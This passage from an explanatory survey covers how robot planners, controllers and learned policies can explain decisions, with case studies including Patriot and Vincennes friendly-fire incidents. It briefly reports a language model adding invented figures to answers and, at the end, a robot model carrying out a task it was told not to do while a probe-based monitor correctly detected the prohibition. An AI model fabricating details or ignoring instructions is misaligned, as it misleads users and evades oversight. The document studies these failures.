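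Krarup and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. In the original plan, which takes 20.0 time units, Jerry delivers both pallets. If a user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, the planner returns a plan that takes 23.5 units. The new plan takes longer because two robots may not occupy the same place, so Jerry has to wait at the next shelf until Tom has gone. The program highlights the steps that differ and the two totals, but it doesn't give this reason, which the user has to find by reading the two plans closely.

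A forced step can also be useless. When a user asked that Tom set up a shelf nobody needed, the planner had Tom do so and then continue as before. This plan satisfies the constraint, but the user learns little from it about whether setting up that shelf could ever help.

Planning again takes time, so Krarup and colleagues measured the delay with 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems. The median extra wait was under 4 seconds for every problem. But for 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the limit of three minutes (six for one of the problems), and the program could report only that it had no plan. This doesn't show that the user's idea was impossible. Questions that removed a step were the hardest, with 30 of 120 unanswered. In another test, each new question was added to the earlier ones, and 20 of 30 problems could still be solved after twelve questions.

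In a user study, 20 people questioned the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with their differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction score on a five-point scale was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about one in ten million, which seems possible only if they treated each answer, rather than each person, as independent. The study measured satisfaction, not whether people understood the plan better. In their comments, several participants asked for information the program leaves out, such as "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

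### Correcting the person's picture of the world

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a different approach, called model reconciliation, in 2017. They argued that when a good plan puzzles people, it is usually because the model in their heads differs from the robot's, so the robot should correct their model. The robot in the collapsed wall example did this when it told its commander about the short cut.

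Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse knows three routes, with costs of 2 through a side door, 4 by the lift and 5 by the ramp. (These numbers are invented too.) The robot takes the ramp because the side door is locked and the lift is out of service, but the nurse doesn't know either fact.

| What the robot reports | Best route in the nurse's corrected model |
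|---|---|
| Nothing | Side door, 2 |
| The door is locked | Lift, 4 |
| The lift is out of service | Side door, 2 |
| Both | Ramp, 5 |

The robot has to report both facts, because after either one alone the nurse can still think of a cheaper route. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. If π is the robot's plan, M the person's model and E the set of corrections, the condition is

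C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E),

where C is the cost of the plan in the corrected model and C* is the lowest cost that any plan has there. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest E that satisfies the condition. The nurse may be wrong about other things, for instance where the robot's charging dock is, but they make no difference to the choice of route and the robot leaves them out.

An explanation that leaves things out can fail later. Suppose the nurse also believes that trolleys are blocking the laundry corridor and that the route through it would otherwise cost 3. In fact the corridor is clear, but the route costs 7. As long as she thinks the corridor is blocked, the ramp makes sense to her. If a porter then tells her the corridor is clear, she will think the robot passed up a route of cost 3, and the explanation will no longer satisfy her.

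After a monotonic explanation, the plan stays optimal in the person's model whatever further true corrections she receives. Here the smallest monotonic explanation has three items: the door, the lift and the real cost of the laundry route. The robot still needn't mention the trolleys or the charging dock. A minimally monotonic explanation is never shorter than a minimally complete one, but it doesn't always include everything in the complete one. For example, if someone thinks that Fetch can drive in any posture, the shortest complete explanation is that "move" needs a tucked arm, while the shortest monotonic one is that "move" needs a lowered torso and that "tuck" lowers it.

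To find the smallest complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries adding one correction, then two and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Each test requires finding an optimal solution to a planning problem, and ten differences between the person's model and the robot's give 1,024 possible corrected models. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, the search took between 2 and 18 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

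The savings in length vary widely. In Blocksworld the smallest complete explanations contained 2 or 3 of the 10 differences, and in a rover problem 1 or 2 of 10. In a logistics problem they contained 4 or all 5 of the 5 differences, so they were little or no shorter than a full list. Sreedharan and colleagues also tested a shortcut that skips the optimality check and instead checks simpler conditions, such as whether every action supplies a causal link. It was much faster on some logistics problems but returned 3 corrections where a complete explanation needed 5.

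Sreedharan and colleagues then ran two studies with maps of a damaged building. In one, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked a separate group to use as little information as possible, most of its explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently pick out the differences that matter but don't usually bother to. However, the researchers had prompted both groups to mark changes on the map, so the study cannot show that people would explain a route this way unprompted.

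In the other study, 27 people earned money for judging correctly whether a route was the best one or just one that worked. Those who asked for an explanation were mostly right, and they could usually tell when an incomplete explanation had left the question open. But about 40% of the time, people didn't ask even though the route was not the best one on their own map. When the route was already the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. Both results conflict with the theory's assumption that people are perfect planners.

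### Guessing what the person knows

The experimenters had handed out the maps, so they knew exactly what each participant's model contained. The most obvious objection to model reconciliation is that a real robot would have to guess what a person's model contains. If the hospital robot wrongly assumes that the nurse has heard about the lift, it will mention only the door and leave her puzzled.

Sreedharan and colleagues propose marking each uncertain item in the person's model as possible. With k such items, there are 2ᵏ models the person might have, and the program can look for a single set of corrections that works for all of them. The hospital robot would then report both the door and the lift, which might tell the nurse something she already knows. The program can also ask her first and then give a shorter explanation. A single set of corrections can also serve several listeners who know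 different things. With 16 possible models, finding a single set took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for finding a separate explanation for each model.

This is a fair reply if the robot knows which items are uncertain. It doesn't help with a misconception that nobody thought to put on the list, and neither a longer list nor more computing time would reveal it.

Krarup and colleagues have other objections to model reconciliation. It assumes that plans are optimal, but no algorithm can find the optimal plan for every problem involving time and numerical quantities. A person may also accept all the facts in the planner's model but have a different idea of what makes a plan good. Model restriction avoids guessing because the person supplies the alternative. However, the person must share the planner's vocabulary of actions and objects and notice something to ask about. The two methods could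 complement each other, as Krarup and colleagues note.

### Arm movements, batteries and other continuous quantities

Much of what a robot does can't be described by a list of true and false facts. A motion planner has to find a path for an arm or a vehicle through continuous space, minimizing an objective function as far as it can while meeting constraints such as avoiding collisions. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues applied contrastive explanation to this problem. They tested it on a simulated Toyota service robot and acted as the puzzled user themselves.

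In one experiment the robot had to grasp a handle, and the user asked why it didn't approach from the front. The user's path was impossible because the robot would have hit something behind it. The program found the nearest possible path, asked whether the user meant that one, and reported that the planner's path had a lower cost. Suggesting a nearby path is useful because few people can draw a feasible path for a robot arm by hand.

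The program can also explain failures by trying the problem again with different combinations of constraints removed. When the robot could not reach a water tap, the program reported that the task would be possible without the speed limit and with the target 15 cm away. The number of combinations doubles with each added constraint, so the method suits problems with few constraints.

Some of the explanations concern the planning algorithm rather than the robot's surroundings. One of the planners that Brandão and colleagues used samples possible positions at random and keeps improving its path until time runs out. The user asked why the robot had not passed a table on the left. The program reran the planner until it found such a path, then answered that the planner would have found it with 30 seconds instead of 10. A developer can use this answer to give the planner more time, but a person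 standing next to the table learns only that the robot missed a route.

Many machines combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a robot whose battery drains as it drives or a pump that switches on and off as a tank fills. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses the method of adding a constraint and planning again to explain plans for such machines. Planning for them is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner returns nothing, the user can't tell whether no plan exists or the planner failed to find one. Sarwar therefore adds a bounded reachability analysis to work out which states the system could reach within a given limit. If none of them satisfies the goal, no plan exists within that limit.

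Sarwar uses irreducible infeasible sets to explain why no plan exists. Each is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were dropped. In an invented example, a drone's flight takes at least 6 minutes, flying uses 5% of the battery per minute and the battery holds 25%. The flight needs at least 30%, so the three constraints conflict. The user can see that a shorter flight, a more efficient motor or a fuller battery would each solve the problem. The program then shows the user the constraints they didn't know about, as in model reconciliation.

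### A language model that describes a lunar rover's plans

People outside planning laboratories don't ask questions in PDDL, but a large language model could translate between them and the planner. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does this for a simulated rover. The rover is modelled on VIPER, a NASA vehicle designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. In the simulation, the rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Its speed is uncertain and depends on the direction of the Sun, which dazzles its cameras.

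The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible next moves and estimates how good each one is by simulating many ways the rest of the day could go. The language model has no part in choosing the route, but it can look up mission documents, the planner's source code and its results, and it can run the planner again under conditions the user sets. If a scientist asks why the rover doesn't visit the sites in another order, the assistant can force that order. In one such test, the plan grew from 20.15 hours to 24.45, which is over the limit. This tool is effectively model restriction, although Ho and colleagues maintain that earlier contrastive methods don't transfer to planners like theirs.

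The assistant and three reduced versions of it, all based on the language model GPT-5.4, answered 115 questions. Another model, Opus 4.8, judged what share of the factual claims in the answers were supported by the data.

| Version | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 26.7% |
| With instructions on style and accuracy | 56.1% |
| With instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| With instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% |

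The full version called all the tools that an expert would have used, with the right settings, on only 46.8% of the questions, although it could sometimes reach a correct answer by other means. Ho and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels for 50 answers. It agreed with them 87.8% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, just above their cut-off of 0.6. When they swapped the models, so that Opus 4.8 answered and GPT-5.4 judged, the share of supported claims fell to 65.3%. That figure means little, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only half the time. Still, they found that Opus 4.8 sometimes added invented details to a correct answer, such as a figure of 1.4 hours that no tool had produced. Nobody tested the assistant with the scientists it was meant for.

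The assistant was weakest when asked for reasons. It reliably answered questions such as how long the plan takes or what happens if the rover visits another site. But its explanations changed when Ho and colleagues rephrased questions such as "why does the path do Y?" When asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty only breaks ties.

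Ho and colleagues call the measure in the table "faithfulness", but it also doesn't establish that an answer names what caused a decision. Every claim in an answer can be supported and the answer can still give the wrong reason for the route. The assistant's instructions forbid it to mention simulated futures, value estimates or reward functions, on the grounds that scientists prefer their own vocabulary, but the search chose the route by comparing those quantities. The assistant can truthfully report that another order takes four hours longer, but it is not allowed to explain how the planner chose this one.

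### Whether a written model makes decisions easier to explain

Advocates of classical methods often claim that planners with explicit models are better suited to explanation than learned policies. The evidence supports this claim, but with large qualifications.

An explanation made from a written model can only be as accurate as the model. If nobody has told the hospital robot that the ramp is icy, it can give a complete, minimal and monotonic explanation for a route on which it will skid. The initial state usually comes from perception, which the plan's causal links do not cover. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model need not match reality. This problem is partly offset because a written model gives people something definite to contradict. A porter who hears that the ramp is the best route can answer that it is covered in ice, and an engineer can then add one line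 to the model. Correcting a learned policy generally means collecting examples and training it again, with less certainty about what else will change. Krarup and colleagues mention an automated drilling project in which people at first questioned the model as a whole, then questioned particular steps once they had come to trust it.

Explanations can also be too long. A plan with 500 steps may have a causal link for every step, which is more than anyone will read. Contrastive questions help by focusing on one decision, and minimal explanations help when only a few of the differences matter. Neither guarantees a short answer, because forcing one early step can change everything that follows and leave the user with two long plans to compare. Sreedharan and colleagues cite work that uses a simplified model to explain plans to people who don't know the details, much as a doctor speaks differently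 to patients and colleagues.

The most serious difficulty is that many planners' choices have no human-readable reason behind them. An optimal planner rejects the foil (the alternative the user asks about) because its plan cost is higher, so comparing costs gives the actual reason. A planner that relies on a heuristic may never have evaluated the foil. In that case, the comparison shows that the choice was defensible, but not why the planner made it.

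Sometimes the planner's choice isn't defensible because a better plan was available. Adding a constraint can only rule plans out, so a restricted problem can never have a better optimum than the original. Yet on the harder benchmarks, many of the random questions that Krarup and colleagues generated led to better plans than the planner had first produced, in one case a third shorter. The correct answer to "why not B?" would have been that the planner had missed B. Model restriction at least exposes such mistakes and gives the user a better plan.

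The advantage therefore comes more from the written model than from the planner. Krarup and colleagues treat the planner as a black box that takes a PDDL model and returns a plan, so their method should in theory work with any planner that accepts PDDL. A learned planner that accepted it could be used to answer the same questions just as well. With a good simulator, an engineer can also make a car controlled by a learned policy take another route and compare the results, but the engineer chooses the measure for that comparison, and the policy may not have used anything like it.

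## Controllers, optimisers and rules that are written down but hard to follow

A planner's written model consists of facts and actions that a nurse or a porter can dispute. The modules that carry out the plan consist mostly of formulas, constants and thresholds. People often call these modules transparent because engineers wrote every line of them too, but this confuses being specified with being understood. A mechanism is specified if somebody has written down everything that determines its output. A person understands it if they can say why it acted as it did on a given occasion. A tax code is fully specified, yet few taxpayers could say why their bill rose by £40. Understanding also varies between people, so a designer can find a mechanism clear even when it baffles the operator.

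### The three terms of a feedback controller

The most common controller in industry is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It computes a command u from the error e, which is the wanted value minus the measured one:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫ e dt + Kd × de/dt.

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd.

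Suppose a controller with Kp = 10, Ki = 1 and Kd = 5 should hold a car at 15 m/s, and its command is a percentage of full throttle. On a long climb, the car has run 1 m/s too slow for 20 seconds. A few seconds later, it passes the top and is 1 m/s too fast.

| Share of the command | On the climb, at 14 m/s | Past the top, at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | +10 | −10 |
| Integral | +20 | +21 |
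| Derivative | −1 | −2 |
| Throttle | 29% | 9% |

A passenger might ask why the car is still using the throttle when it is already going too fast. The table shows that the integral term is still making up for a hill that the car has already passed. This explanation is faithful because the command is just the sum of the three shares. For the car that stopped beside the traffic cone, the same log would show whether the controller had commanded that much braking or the brake had delivered more than was commanded.

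Even this explanation has gaps. The integral's share adds up recent errors, so explaining it requires a record of the last half minute. The shares also don't show why Ki is 1, a value an engineer may have chosen on a flat test track. A robot arm with six joints may have six of these loops, and each joint disturbs the others as it moves. Each loop's command still splits into three parts, but an engineer who wants to know why the hand shook must compare 18 parts over time. Engineers can often use control theory to prove that such a loop will settle, but the proof doesn't explain a particular command.

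### When a limit is the reason

Model predictive control replaces the fixed formula with an optimisation. Many times a second, the controller uses a model of the vehicle to predict its motion over the next few seconds. It looks for the series of commands that has the lowest total penalty and stays within all the limits. It carries out only the first command, then measures the result and solves the problem again.

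A single decision shows how such a controller can supply reasons. The planner has asked for 15 m/s, but the street has a limit of 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. The controller has to

minimise (v − 15)² subject to v ≤ 8.

Without the limit, the best speed would be 15. With it, the best speed is 8 and the cost is 49. The limit is active, which means that the solution lies right up against it. To solve the problem, one adds the limit to the cost with a multiplier λ, giving (v − 15)² + λ(v − 8), and sets the slope with respect to v to zero:

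2(v − 15) + λ = 0.

At v = 8 this gives λ = 14. The multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if somebody relaxed the limit. Raising the limit to 9 would lower the cost from 49 to 36, a drop of 13 rather than 14, because the rate falls from 14 to 12 between the two speeds.

Now suppose the road also has a bend that is safe at up to 12 m/s. This second limit is inactive, so its multiplier is zero, and removing it would change nothing. An engineer can conclude that the car is doing 8 m/s because of the street limit, not the bend. This answers the contrastive question "why 8 and not 9?" Krarup and colleagues had to plan again to answer such questions, whereas a multiplier comes with the original solution. However, the multiplier holds only for small changes.

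The multipliers become harder to interpret as the problem grows. With 50 time steps and 10 limits on each, one solution has 500 multipliers, so a controller that solves the problem 20 times a second produces 10,000 every second. Most are zero, but a nonzero one may belong to a moment two seconds ahead, when the car would otherwise pass too close to a cone, and a different limit may be active in the next solution.

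Several limits can also bind at once. If the bend were also safe only up to 8 m/s, any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 14 would satisfy the equations. The solver might report 14 for the street limit and 0 for the bend. An engineer would then expect a higher street limit to make the car faster, but the bend would still limit it to 8 m/s. Engineers also often replace hard limits with heavy penalties so that the solver always finds an answer. No single limit then stops the car from going faster, and its speed results from a balance between weights.

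Non-convex problems, in which the cost can have several separate low points, cause the most trouble. Suppose a cone stands in the middle of a lane. The car must pass at least 1 metre to one side of it, and the planner's ideal position is 0.2 metres to the right of the centre line. Passing on the right has a cost of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and passing on the left has a cost of (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Many solvers start from a guess, often the previous solution, and improve it until no small change helps. If the guess lies on the left, the solver stays there and returns a multiplier of 2.4 for the clearance. This multiplier correctly gives the rate at which the cost would fall if the required clearance on that side were reduced, but it does not show that the path on the right has a lower cost, or that the car went left because the search began there.

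### State machines and behaviour trees

Another module decides whether the robot should drive, wait or recharge. Engineers often write it as a finite-state machine, which is a list of modes with conditions for switching between them. Its log might contain the line "14:02:07, DRIVE to STOP, distance below 5 m", which most people can read without training.

A behaviour tree arranges the same kind of choices by priority. The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second. The leaves are conditions and actions, and each returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds. A delivery robot's tree might first check whether the battery is below 20%, then whether something is blocking the path, and otherwise deliver. If the trace shows "battery low: failure; path blocked: success;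 wait: running", the robot is waiting because it has detected an obstacle. The trace also shows why the robot isn't delivering, since delivery comes lower in the order.

Marfil and colleagues list behaviour trees among the representations robots use to generate explanations. An engineer can sometimes answer counterfactual questions by rerunning the tree on the recorded values with one condition changed.

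A state machine with 5 modes has at most 20 transitions, while one with 50 can have 2,450. Three machines with 10 modes each, running side by side, have 1,000 possible combinations of modes. Behaviour trees are easier to extend, because an engineer can add a branch without rewriting all the others. But the effect of a branch depends on everything that comes before it, and branches often share stored values. A trace may show that one branch read the value "door closed" without showing which other branch wrote it, or when.

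Simple rules can also produce behaviour that nobody wrote into them. A battery often gives a lower reading under load. The delivery robot might read 19% and turn towards its charger, recover to 21% on a downhill stretch, turn back to its delivery, and drop to 19% again on the way up. The trace explains each turn correctly, but to explain why the robot has been driving back and forth for ten minutes, an engineer has to look at the whole series of traces, the slope and the battery.

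### Fitting simple rules to an existing controller

Engineers can explain a specified but hard-to-follow controller using only its inputs and outputs. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, argue that many theoretically rigorous controllers are too mathematically complex for engineers and operators to follow. Their program feeds sample states into a controller, records its commands and fits a small set of if-then rules that imitate it. The rules are fuzzy, meaning each applies to a degree. For example, a speed can count as partly "negative" and partly "neutral". The output is a weighted average over the rules.

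Their first example is a pole balanced on a moving cart. They took the system from a 2003 paper that Lam co-wrote, so one of the three already knew how its controller worked. The controller was itself fuzzy. The program summarised it in nine rules, one of which applies a strong negative force when the pole's tilt and angular velocity are both negative. The rules showed that the controller responds more to how fast the pole turns than to how far it tilts. A language model, GPT-5.2, put this into a paragraph of plain English.

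Such a copy can mislead as an explanation, because it can match a controller's commands closely at one moment and still describe a machine that would behave differently a few seconds later. Yin and colleagues first fitted one set of rules to the whole range of states, and its commands were off by about 103 on average, where forces reached about 21,000. Rules fitted only to states near one starting point were off by about 5. Yet when these local rules controlled the cart in simulation, the pole's angle strayed from its original course slightly more than it had with the global rules (0.0247 against 0.0228), because the pole soon moved away from the starting point, where the local rules were accurate. After further fitting to global data and to the simulated motion, the error in the angle fell to 0.0012.

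The program also imitated a learned policy that steers a small wheeled robot around obstacles. The fuzzy rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for the linear model of LIME, a widely used explanation method. Yin and colleagues describe their users as simulated, and no real engineer or operator tested whether the rules helped. The work shows that researchers now build after-the-fact explainers for classical controllers as well as neural networks.

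### Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot is a US Army air-defence missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them, for instance as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software, using criteria that people had written, twice classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft, killing three airmen.

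In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the crew authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal account by a psychologist who had worked on the system for 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, but Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where mistakes in classification are more likely.

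The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement let the Patriot crew fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew followed them.

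A friendly aircraft normally identifies itself through a transponder that answers coded radio signals, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sent the encrypted Mode 4 signal and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered Mode 1 either.

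The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training had concentrated on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system rather than on recognising false alarms.

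Accounts of the timing differ. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley writes that the crew had less than 10 seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may cover different intervals, but in either case the crew had no time to study how the software worked.

### The F/A-18 and an order with two meanings

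After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they let batteries stay in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. On 2 April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at the battalion's command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires on a hostile track, so the battery launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile for it to hit, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby.

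The rule was fully specified, and anyone who had seen its three conditions together (automatic mode, hostile track, launcher ready) could have predicted the launch. The officer who triggered it did not understand what his order would do. Hawley thinks he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

The official summary differs on this point. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery took the jet for a missile, the command centre agreed, and then a second battery made the same mistake. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Each report made the other operators more confident. Such agreement is good evidence only if the observers are likely to make different mistakes, and two batteries that run the same software and track the same object may well make the same one.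 The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that neither crew training nor procedures took this into account. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

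The crews also needed to know how often a missile symbol was likely to be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine ballistic-missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false missile symbols alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the symbols would be friendly aircraft. The error rate is invented, but it shows that a rule can classify almost all aircraft correctly and still be wrong in many of its missile reports.

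The largely automatic procedure did the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. The board still recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

### The USS Vincennes and what a display leaves out

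On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for a fighter diving towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked the aircraft correctly and recorded it climbing. Some of the crew nevertheless reported that its altitude was falling. The large screens in the command centre did not show altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display and compare it with an earlier one.

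| Aircraft | Failures in the written rules | Failures in what the crew could see or check |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria so broad that a descending jet met them; self-defence rules that allowed a launch on that basis | No transponder reply, no Mode 1 codes, no data link, little time |
| F/A-18, 2003 | In Hawley's account, automatic fire as soon as a launcher was ready | A false track, and reports that seemed to confirm one another |
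| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No error in the system's track of the aircraft | Altitude trend hard to read during a fight |

Training belongs in both columns, since it determined whether the crews knew what the rules would do and what was worth checking.

Better explanations would have helped these crews to different degrees. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. They could have read a display of the grounds, "steep descent towards you, no Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 not checked", in the minute they had, and it might have raised a doubt. But a crew trained to trust the system could have taken the same words as confirmation. A working data link would probably have helped more, because it would have given them evidence from outside the battery. On the Vincennes, an upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol, showing that it was climbing, might have been enough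 without any account of how Aegis worked.

The lessons spread slowly. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the documents of the Army programme that was supposed to fit Patriot to its operators, although specialists had discussed the case widely. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Instructors now teach crews how to question a classification.

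They have also happened in war since then. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported that US Central Command was investigating the cause at the time. Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* gave two competing accounts, one blaming a Patriot battery and the other a Kuwaiti fighter.

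In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired two missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one of the jets. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in his command centre could not help him regain it.

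## Reading concepts and features inside learned policies

The board of inquiry into the Tornado could point to written criteria that the aircraft had met. A learned policy is a neural network with no written criteria, goals, preconditions or costs. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of them, until its outputs resemble good driving or skilled handling. If the hospital robot had a learned policy and took the ramp, nobody could look up whether it had recorded the lift as out of service, or correct the entry.

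An engineer can still record everything the network computes. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next, but the numbers come without labels for what they represent. Researchers have several methods for assigning labels, and each requires a check that the labels are correct.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation names what caused the decision, so engineers can test an explanation by changing only what it names and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. If a car's screen reads "Stopping for pedestrian", an engineer can delete the pedestrian from the planner's input and rerun that moment. If the car still stops, the explanation is in doubt.

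If a car still stops after the pedestrian is deleted from its input, the claim that it stopped for the pedestrian is in doubt but not disproved, because the car may have had two sufficient reasons to stop. When there is a pedestrian on the crossing and a red light above it, deleting either one makes no difference. The edit itself can also affect the result. Painting over the pedestrian leaves a grey smear in the image, and a network that has never seen one may brake for it. Researchers therefore often compare the edit's effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

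### Heat maps of the camera image

Early researchers on learned driving looked for explanations in the camera image. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from video. One layer assigned a weight to each cell of a coarse grid over the image, and the steering depended on the weighted sum of the features the network had extracted from the cells. Plotted over the image, the weights form a heat map with bright patches on, for example, lane markings or the car ahead. Because a bright patch might not affect the steering, Kim and Canny masked each patch in turn, ran the network again and kept only the patches that did.

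Many heat maps come without that second step. They colour each pixel according to how strongly a tiny change in it would alter the output, or use some refinement of this idea. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. A map that looks the same after the weights are randomised can't explain what the network has learned.

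Even a sound heat map shows only where the cause lies, not what it is. A bright patch on a traffic cone looks the same whether the network misclassified the cone as a pedestrian or classified it correctly and left too little room. Masking has the same limit. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) masked one cell of the workspace for ACT, a learned policy for two-armed robots, and its success rate at transferring a cube fell from 100% to 10%. The policy evidently depends on that part of the scene, but the experiment doesn't show what information it uses from there.

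### Detected objects and predicted paths

An end-to-end driving system can also produce intermediate results that people can read. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a system whose tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning modules are trained together. Engineers can display the road users it has detected and the paths it expects them to take. If the car stops for a cone and the display shows a pedestrian there, engineers know to check the tracking module first.

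However, the modules of such a system pass lists of numbers, called activations, to one another, and the boxes on the screen are decoded from those activations. The planner may respond to information in them that no box shows, or ignore an object that has a box. Deleting a box from the display doesn't affect the planned path, so an engineer has to alter the activations behind the box to test the explanation. One of UniAD's readable outputs does affect the path directly. A final step pushes the path away from areas where the system predicts other road users will be, so an engineer can edit that prediction and see the path change.

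### Naming the activations of robot arms

Many new robot arms run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked whether any of the model's earlier knowledge of words survives the further training and affects the robot's movements.

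Part of each layer in such a network adds up fixed lists of numbers, each weighted by its own neuron. Häon and colleagues found the words that each list makes most likely, picked out neurons associated with "fast", "slow", "up" and similar words, and held them at a chosen value while the robot worked. In simulation, the hand of an arm controlled by the model OpenVLA moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up. On a real arm running another model, π0-FAST, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" ones the slowest. The "high" and "fast" neurons made no clear difference, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast. Holding randomly chosen neurons had little effect, which supports the link between the selected neurons and their words.

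These experiments measured height and speed, not whether the robot finished its task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Steering a robot through its neurons also doesn't necessarily explain its ordinary behavior. Turning up the "slow" neurons shows that they can slow the arm, but something else may have slowed it on an ordinary run.

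Researchers more commonly read activations with a probe, a small model trained to recover some fact from them. Grant and colleagues trained probes on five vision-language-action models and could identify, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction the robot had received. Yet when they told one of the models, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A monitor built on the probe could therefore correctly detect the prohibition even as the model carried out the prohibited task.

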